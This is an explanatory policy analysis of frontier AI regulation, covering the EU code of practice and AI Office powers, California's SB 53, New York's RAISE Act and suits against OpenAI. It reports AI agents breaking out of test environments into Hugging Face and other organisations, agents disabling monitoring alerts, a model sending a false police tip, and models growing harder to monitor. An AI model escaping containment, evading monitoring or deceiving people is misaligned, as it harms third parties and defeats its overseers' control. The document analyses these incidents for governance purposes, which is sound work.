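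The experts also removed key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office common measures of whether companies were keeping their commitments. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and told participants not to expect indicators in the final version, saying they had focused on simplifying the text and adding essential details. Their drafting principles also include avoiding unnecessary proxy measures and rules that companies could get around, and a badly chosen indicator is both. The final version cut the number of commitments for the most capable models from 16 in this draft to ten.

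These cuts are hard to trace to any particular company. The chairs credited feedback from stakeholders in general, including 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. Their list of consultations includes workshops specifically for AI companies but none for civil society groups, though those groups took part in the general working groups. Gil Gasiola notes that companies were also pressing the EU at the time to delay the Act's obligations for two years. Industry therefore had more opportunities to influence the text, but this doesn't prove that it got the cuts it wanted.

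Without indicators, the AI Office has to read each company's report and judge whether its reasons are good enough. The EU's disinformation code did promise common indicators, but the platforms couldn't agree on them.

### Criteria set in advance, and reasons in writing

The code requires a company to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. By then the company may have finished most of its tests, and it could fit its levels to the results.

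A company can also change its framework later, if it records how and why in a changelog. Suppose a developer's framework requires stricter safeguards for any model that completes at least 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 45%. The developer could raise the threshold to 50%, explaining that the tasks had become too easy to indicate real danger. That explanation might be true, since OpenAI is considering retiring tests for a similar reason. The changelog would at least let the AI Office see that the change came after the result.

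The code requires companies to include a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, safeguards that users might get around, and later improvements to the model. It only requires this margin to be "appropriate", whereas European bank inspectors can add such a margin themselves if a bank leaves it out.

The company sends its written justification to the AI Office in a report on each model. It has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. This is useful because it commits the company to a statement that later events can contradict. The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model's release. It normally receives the report by the day the model goes on sale, but if it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter version and wait up to 15 working days for the rest. The public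 gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Outside evaluators

Gil Gasiola calls the code's requirement to allow outside evaluation controversial. Before releasing a model, signatories must let qualified outsiders test it for each systemic risk. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company, which must give them enough time, information and computing power. After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days, and it may not retaliate against them.

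These rules are better than those for European platforms, which choose and pay their own auditors. But an AI company still chooses its evaluators, and in two cases it does not need any.

One exemption applies if the company searches early and fails to find anyone qualified. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 working days. An exempt company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is understandable in a field with few experts, but the company itself judges who is qualified.

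The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The earlier model counts as a safe reference if it was on the market before the code came out, or if the company assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. The company must also know the earlier model well and have no other reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. A company's own judgment that one model was safe can therefore exempt a later model from outside testing.

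The code also lets companies disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The text seems to allow a company to use each exempt model as the reference for the next. If each of ten models scored 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 20% higher than the first, and no outsider would have had to test any of them. This would stretch the rule, because the company would have to ignore the accumulated increase. The exemption also shouldn't cover a developer's most powerful new model, which usually scores well above its predecessor. It mainly spares companies from paying for new tests of smaller and cheaper versions.

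### Signing, and refusing to sign

According to the code's objectives, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a company had kept every commitment but still not done enough about a risk. This protects against a company that writes weak criteria and follows them perfectly. But to make such a finding, the Office would have to explain why the criteria were too weak, which would require some view of its own on how much risk is acceptable.

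A company commits an offence under the Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk as Article 55 requires, not merely by breaking the code or its own framework.

The Commission's list has 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that the safety chapter doesn't cover. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency. Companies can therefore choose which chapters to sign, but they can't drop individual commitments within a chapter, the way Google dropped fact-checking under the disinformation code.

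Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers has signed it either. These companies are still bound by Article 55 if they offer a sufficiently capable model in the EU, but they haven't promised to write measurable risk levels, admit outside evaluators or stop if a risk is unacceptable. The AI Office has to judge them against the Act's much vaguer wording. Refusing to sign may therefore give a company more freedom over its definitions but less certainty that the Office will accept them.

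### The AI Office's powers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year and had to ask for access to models. When it wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, a spokesperson could only promise that the Commission would get access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

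Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National regulators don't have these powers, because Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive authority over general-purpose models. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, covers practical details, including how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to test it.

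Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers of the AI Office among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The Office is small, however. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The FAA had 45 people overseeing the Boeing unit that approved the company's own designs, and they still missed the change to MCAS. The jobs differ, but the AI Office has to cover a whole industry with fewer people.

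### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most capable models got additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

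A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude gained access to three outside organisations during tests. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that both companies informed EU officials. The code requires signatories to report a serious cyberattack by their model within five days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI reportedly became aware of its models' attack a week after it happened. Companies that monitor their models less closely therefore get more time to report, which is an odd incentive.

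According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The questions about risk assessment relate most closely to the companies' own definitions of harm. A company that underestimated its model's abilities before the break-in now has to explain what it changed.

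On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By early December, the Commission had not announced a finding on any company's acceptance criteria.

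OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with the code, may be a test case. The code requires companies to define measurable levels for each of its four risks, including harmful manipulation, but the framework defines none for manipulation. On a plain reading this falls short of the code, unless OpenAI has given the AI Office something it hasn't published.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

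However risk is defined, the investigations may fail because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Euronews wrote in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the cases raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for such cases, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

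The code is clearer than the Act here. Signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the exemption applies, the only rules for dangerous tests will be ones the companies chose to accept.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers must be able to study a dangerous ability before anyone can protect against it, but it is poorly suited to models that can leave the laboratory by themselves. A chemical company whose experiment poisoned a neighbouring town would not expect to escape responsibility just because it had not yet started selling the chemical.

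### Definitions the AI Office does not control

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. The code requires companies to justify their criteria, but they have wide discretion over what counts as a good justification and how much to explain. Martino Lena argues that more access to documents and models doesn't solve this, because a company's report can present a value judgment as a technical method.

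The main example is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers when it tested for dangerous knowledge. This makes OpenAI more likely to overstate a danger and less likely to miss one. Martino Lena finds the decision defensible, but OpenAI does not describe it in its document as a choice between two kinds of error, and no rule required it to. Another company could count refusals as wrong answers, get a lower score for the same model and describe its method just as fully.

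Martino Lena also points to OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. With better science, OpenAI can measure how often its monitors fail, but science can't determine how much failure is tolerable. Outside experts don't decide that either if they grade a model against standards that its developer wrote.

The proposed remedy is a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's development where companies must make such judgments. Each company would report what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then compare companies, as Plosser and Santos compared banks, and notice, for instance, that one always makes the more convenient choice. The list alone would not make any company choose differently.

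Uuk reports that The Future Society and other groups warned in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about test results and computing power. Checking these claims is probably more urgent than Martino Lena's list, because debating a company's judgment is of little use if its numbers are wrong. The AI Office has started to ask experts how evaluators could work inside AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

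The usual objection to fixed safety standards is that they soon go out of date. Martino Lena accepts that they may be the wrong target when the technology moves so fast, and the evidence supports this for tests. If a regulator had written OpenAI's biological tests into law in 2025, companies would now have to run some that OpenAI has since dropped. The code's reference to the state of the art is a reasonable way to avoid this problem.

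The reply is much weaker for thresholds. A virology quiz can become useless in a year, but the number of extra deaths or amount of extra damage society will accept doesn't change when a new model comes out. Bank regulators have revised their methods for measuring risk several times since 1988 and kept the 8% ratio throughout. They could do this because loans default often enough to test the estimates. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so a limit on expected deaths would leave companies to estimate the deaths, and the dispute would then be about those estimates instead of the threshold.

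The AI Office could also tighten the companies' definitions without setting numbers itself. Signatories agreed to interpret the code in line with the Office's guidance, and many of its key words, such as "appropriate", are open to interpretation. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report draws on practice in other dangerous industries and turns a few general sentences into a detailed checklist. A similar checklist for Commitment 4 could specify what a company has to show before it calls a risk acceptable, such as how many extra attacks it expects and why it considers that number tolerable.

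## California's frontier AI law and the states that followed

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophe but leaves each large AI developer to write its own thresholds and tests for the risk of causing one, with no equivalent of the EU's code of practice. Developers must publish these rules and follow them. In the law's first year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring its published rules, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without triggering any duty to report it.

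### What the legislature defined

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model also has to do it by one of three routes:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
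- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list omits harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires every signatory to assess. The Act also excludes dangerous information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model.

This limits what companies can define, since no developer can decide that more than 50 deaths are not a catastrophe. But the definition covers only how bad the outcome is, and the California statute has no figure for how likely a catastrophe may be. The FAA tells Boeing both what counts as catastrophic and how rarely it may happen. If two developers in California each estimate that their model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people, the law allows one to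 withhold its model as too dangerous and the other to release because its published framework accepts any chance below 5%.

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage the risks. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators can therefore comply by saying so.

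The legislature was much firmer about whom the law covers, setting numerical thresholds that leave companies no room for interpretation. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure, and the full duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million.

Developers can change their frameworks at any time, and have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore seems to let a company raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't see these summaries.

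### What was dropped on the way

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

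"Reasonable care" is an old standard from accident law under which a court, not the company, ultimately decides which precautions were needed. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected losses by $10 million, so a court would probably find it unreasonable to leave it out, even if the company's own framework didn't call for it. But the court rules after the event, so a developer can't know beforehand exactly which precautions the court will expect.

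Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight members of Congress from California intervened over the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The new law also singles out models by size and companies by revenue, so model size was probably not the only problem.

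SB 53 lost further provisions before it passed. The table shows the main changes. The figures for the 2025 draft and most of those for the final law come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, earlier draft in 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on releasing a dangerous model | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | None | None |
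| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Size of the catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who keeps the coverage up to date | A state board | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
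| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million between the two bills. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee says that the September 2025 changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

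Not every change helped the companies. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 casualties to 50. This may have been an easy concession, because the threshold matters less when the company decides what chance of reaching it is acceptable.

The audits were probably the most important loss. Under the draft, outside auditors would eventually have checked whether a company was following its framework. Under the final law, a developer only has to report how far it involved outside evaluators, and it can choose not to involve any.

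### OpenAI's two frameworks

Companies' duty to follow their own rules got its first public test in September 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether to release a model. The company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 for regulators. According to Forlini, that framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model for the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give it a tier from one to three for each.

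OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for all three contain no tiers and no sections for the four categories. In them, OpenAI instead rates the models under its Preparedness Framework and gives Astra a Critical rating for hacking.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer governance framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. On this view, the governance framework restates OpenAI's practices for regulators, and the assessments themselves are already in the safety documents under other names.

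That is a decent answer for cyberattacks and weapons, which the Preparedness Framework covers in detail. A reader who knows that Astra is rated Critical for hacking learns little more from being told it is in tier three. A court might treat the missing labels as a technicality.

The answer doesn't work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. Its nearest equivalent is AI that speeds up AI research, but a model could be poor at research and still escape from a test. SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as one of its three routes to catastrophe, and it requires the report on each new model to summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. So either OpenAI assessed the risk and didn't publish a summary, or it never made the assessment it had promised. Both look like violations, unless OpenAI can show that it addressed the risk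 elsewhere. The omission is especially hard to excuse for Astra, which came out six weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test.

The complaint is weakest on manipulation because OpenAI had defined no tiers for that risk and so had none to report. Its three tiers for loss of control gave the Midas Project something to check, but its vague language about manipulation didn't. The law therefore gives the next company to write a framework a bad incentive to promise less, since that makes it harder to accuse the company of breaking its own rules. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said of the law, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

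The possible penalty is also small. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $6 million if failing to follow the framework and failing to publish the results count separately. Even $6 million is 1.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with full duties under the law, and OpenAI's revenue is much higher.

Still, without SB 53 this complaint would have had no legal force. Companies dropped voluntary promises in 2025 and 2026 without legal consequences. Under the law, a group with no inside information can now compare two public documents and identify a possible violation.

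### Why the break-in at Hugging Face did not count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although the state said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho.

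The reason is the definition, which has four parts. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and the same is true of stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The break-in plainly involved a loss of control, but it injured nobody.

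The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This part comes closest, and it doesn't require an injury. But the developer is the first to decide whether the risk rose materially, and no numerical threshold defines "materially". A more awkward example came in October, when OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI filed that with the state, the filing is confidential.

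Legislators had narrowed this definition in September 2025 by restricting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, so the earlier draft might have covered the break-in. The final law is also inconsistent, because its whistleblower section still counts stolen weights as a critical incident if the theft damages property, but its reporting section does not.

Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would probably have done better on reporting, because it counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that its duty of care would have applied, because the break-in happened during an evaluation. The bill required basic security before training began, but its main safeguards against critical harm were due only before a developer used a model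 for something other than training or reasonable evaluation.

The same incident was reportable in Europe, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and set security requirements throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

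This would close the most obvious gap, and OpenAI deserves some credit for asking. But it also proposed a definition of the incidents to monitor for: conduct that could get past another party's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information". The break-in at Hugging Face fits that definition, but a model that wiped a hospital's records without reading them might not, and neither would one that took over its own developer's systems. In another 2026 incident, an Anthropic model reportedly sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which required no break-in. OpenAI's wording describes the accident it had just had, and a regulator would probably have started from a longer list of incidents.

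### The Attorney General's suit

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law covers public nuisances, traditionally things like a polluted river or a blocked road. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53.

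SB 53 could still matter in the case. An "unlawful" practice can be a breach of another statute, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published framework, the alleged failure would also violate SB 53.

SB 53 provides only for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but under the older laws a judge can order a company to change how it works. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants such an order and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. SB 53 allows this because it states that its duties are in addition to those under other laws.

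According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, after missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using an environment with known flaws to test models it knew to be dangerous.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows about only a few of these incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the rest, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

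The figure comes from the plaintiff's account of what OpenAI said, and "lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one attacking a company. The figure is still relevant to SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the other losses of control were like the one at Hugging Face, those summaries will omit all of them.

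OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. The complaint about being singled out is fair, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, but it is a poor defence of the testing.

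Four days earlier, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one case (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to rely on the older law as well.

Both suits would have a judge decide whether a company's precautions were good enough, regardless of its framework. This is close to the duty of care that Newsom vetoed, though much less certain, because no court has settled whether a badly contained AI test is a public nuisance. If the state wins, a judge's view of what was reasonable will matter more than OpenAI's own thresholds. If it loses, companies will have good reason to think that California can only require them to follow their own frameworks.

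### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, since it would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Penalties would have gone up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

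Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York, the two largest states to take up the question, both began with an outside standard for how much risk is too much but ended up leaving that standard to the developer.

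New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat offenders face higher fines. New York is also setting up an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, to assess the large developers and publish a yearly report. California divides the work among an emergency agency, a technology department and the Attorney General, none of which is responsible for judging whether a framework is adequate.

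The office may matter more than the penalties. Bank supervisors could challenge a bank's estimates partly because they saw other banks' figures for the same borrowers. Similarly, an office that reads every developer's framework could at least notice which one has the weakest thresholds. The law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, giving developers a third set of state rules to follow.

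### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters usually defend these laws with the phrase "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California puts SB 53 into practice will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Its 13 authors include Marta Ziosi and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto.

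The part of the argument that favors trusting developers is reasonable, because any probability limit in the statute would have been a guess, as it would have been in the EU code. The California Legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Making publication compulsory mostly affects the laggards, and it stops the leaders from quietly abandoning the practice. Voluntary schemes had trouble both bringing in laggards and keeping participants, as when X left the EU's disinformation code.

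The law's provisions for verification are weaker. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to enforce the law through "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The events of 2026 fit this description well. A nonprofit noticed the missing risk tiers, OpenAI announced the break-in, and the Attorney General got the figure of 80 only by investigating under other laws.

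Whistleblower protections are the strongest check in the Act. They cover employees who report a serious danger or a violation, and a company that punishes one must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. But the protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who sees that monitoring has been switched off has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The final Act also leaves out contractors, whom an earlier draft covered.

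The Act also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This helps against a company that lies, but much less against one that sincerely believes its own optimistic estimate, which was at least part of Boeing's problem.

The Toxics Release Inventory put pressure on American factories without limiting their emissions. Factories reported the same chemicals in the same units, so anyone could rank them. By contrast, SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure anything in the same way, so a reader who learns that one company found "tier two" and another found "High" can't tell which model is more dangerous.

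California could fix some of these problems fairly easily by restoring the audits and adding a few standard tests that every large developer must run and report. Neither change would require the state to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the current Act, the Department of Technology's yearly advice to the legislature doesn't have to address these problems, only whether to update the definitions of who is covered.

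### Who would set the thresholds under a federal law

SB 53 gives way wherever a federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace it entirely. Who would then set the thresholds depends on the bill. If Congress copied California, as ARI fears, developers would set them for the whole country, and states that wanted something stricter might lose the power to require it. Under a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Department of Energy would instead run a testing programme for the most advanced systems. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, against California's $1 million per violation. Companies would no longer do the measuring, but the bill contains no pass mark. The department would have to propose permanent rules to Congress later, so the decision about how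 much risk is too much would be postponed.
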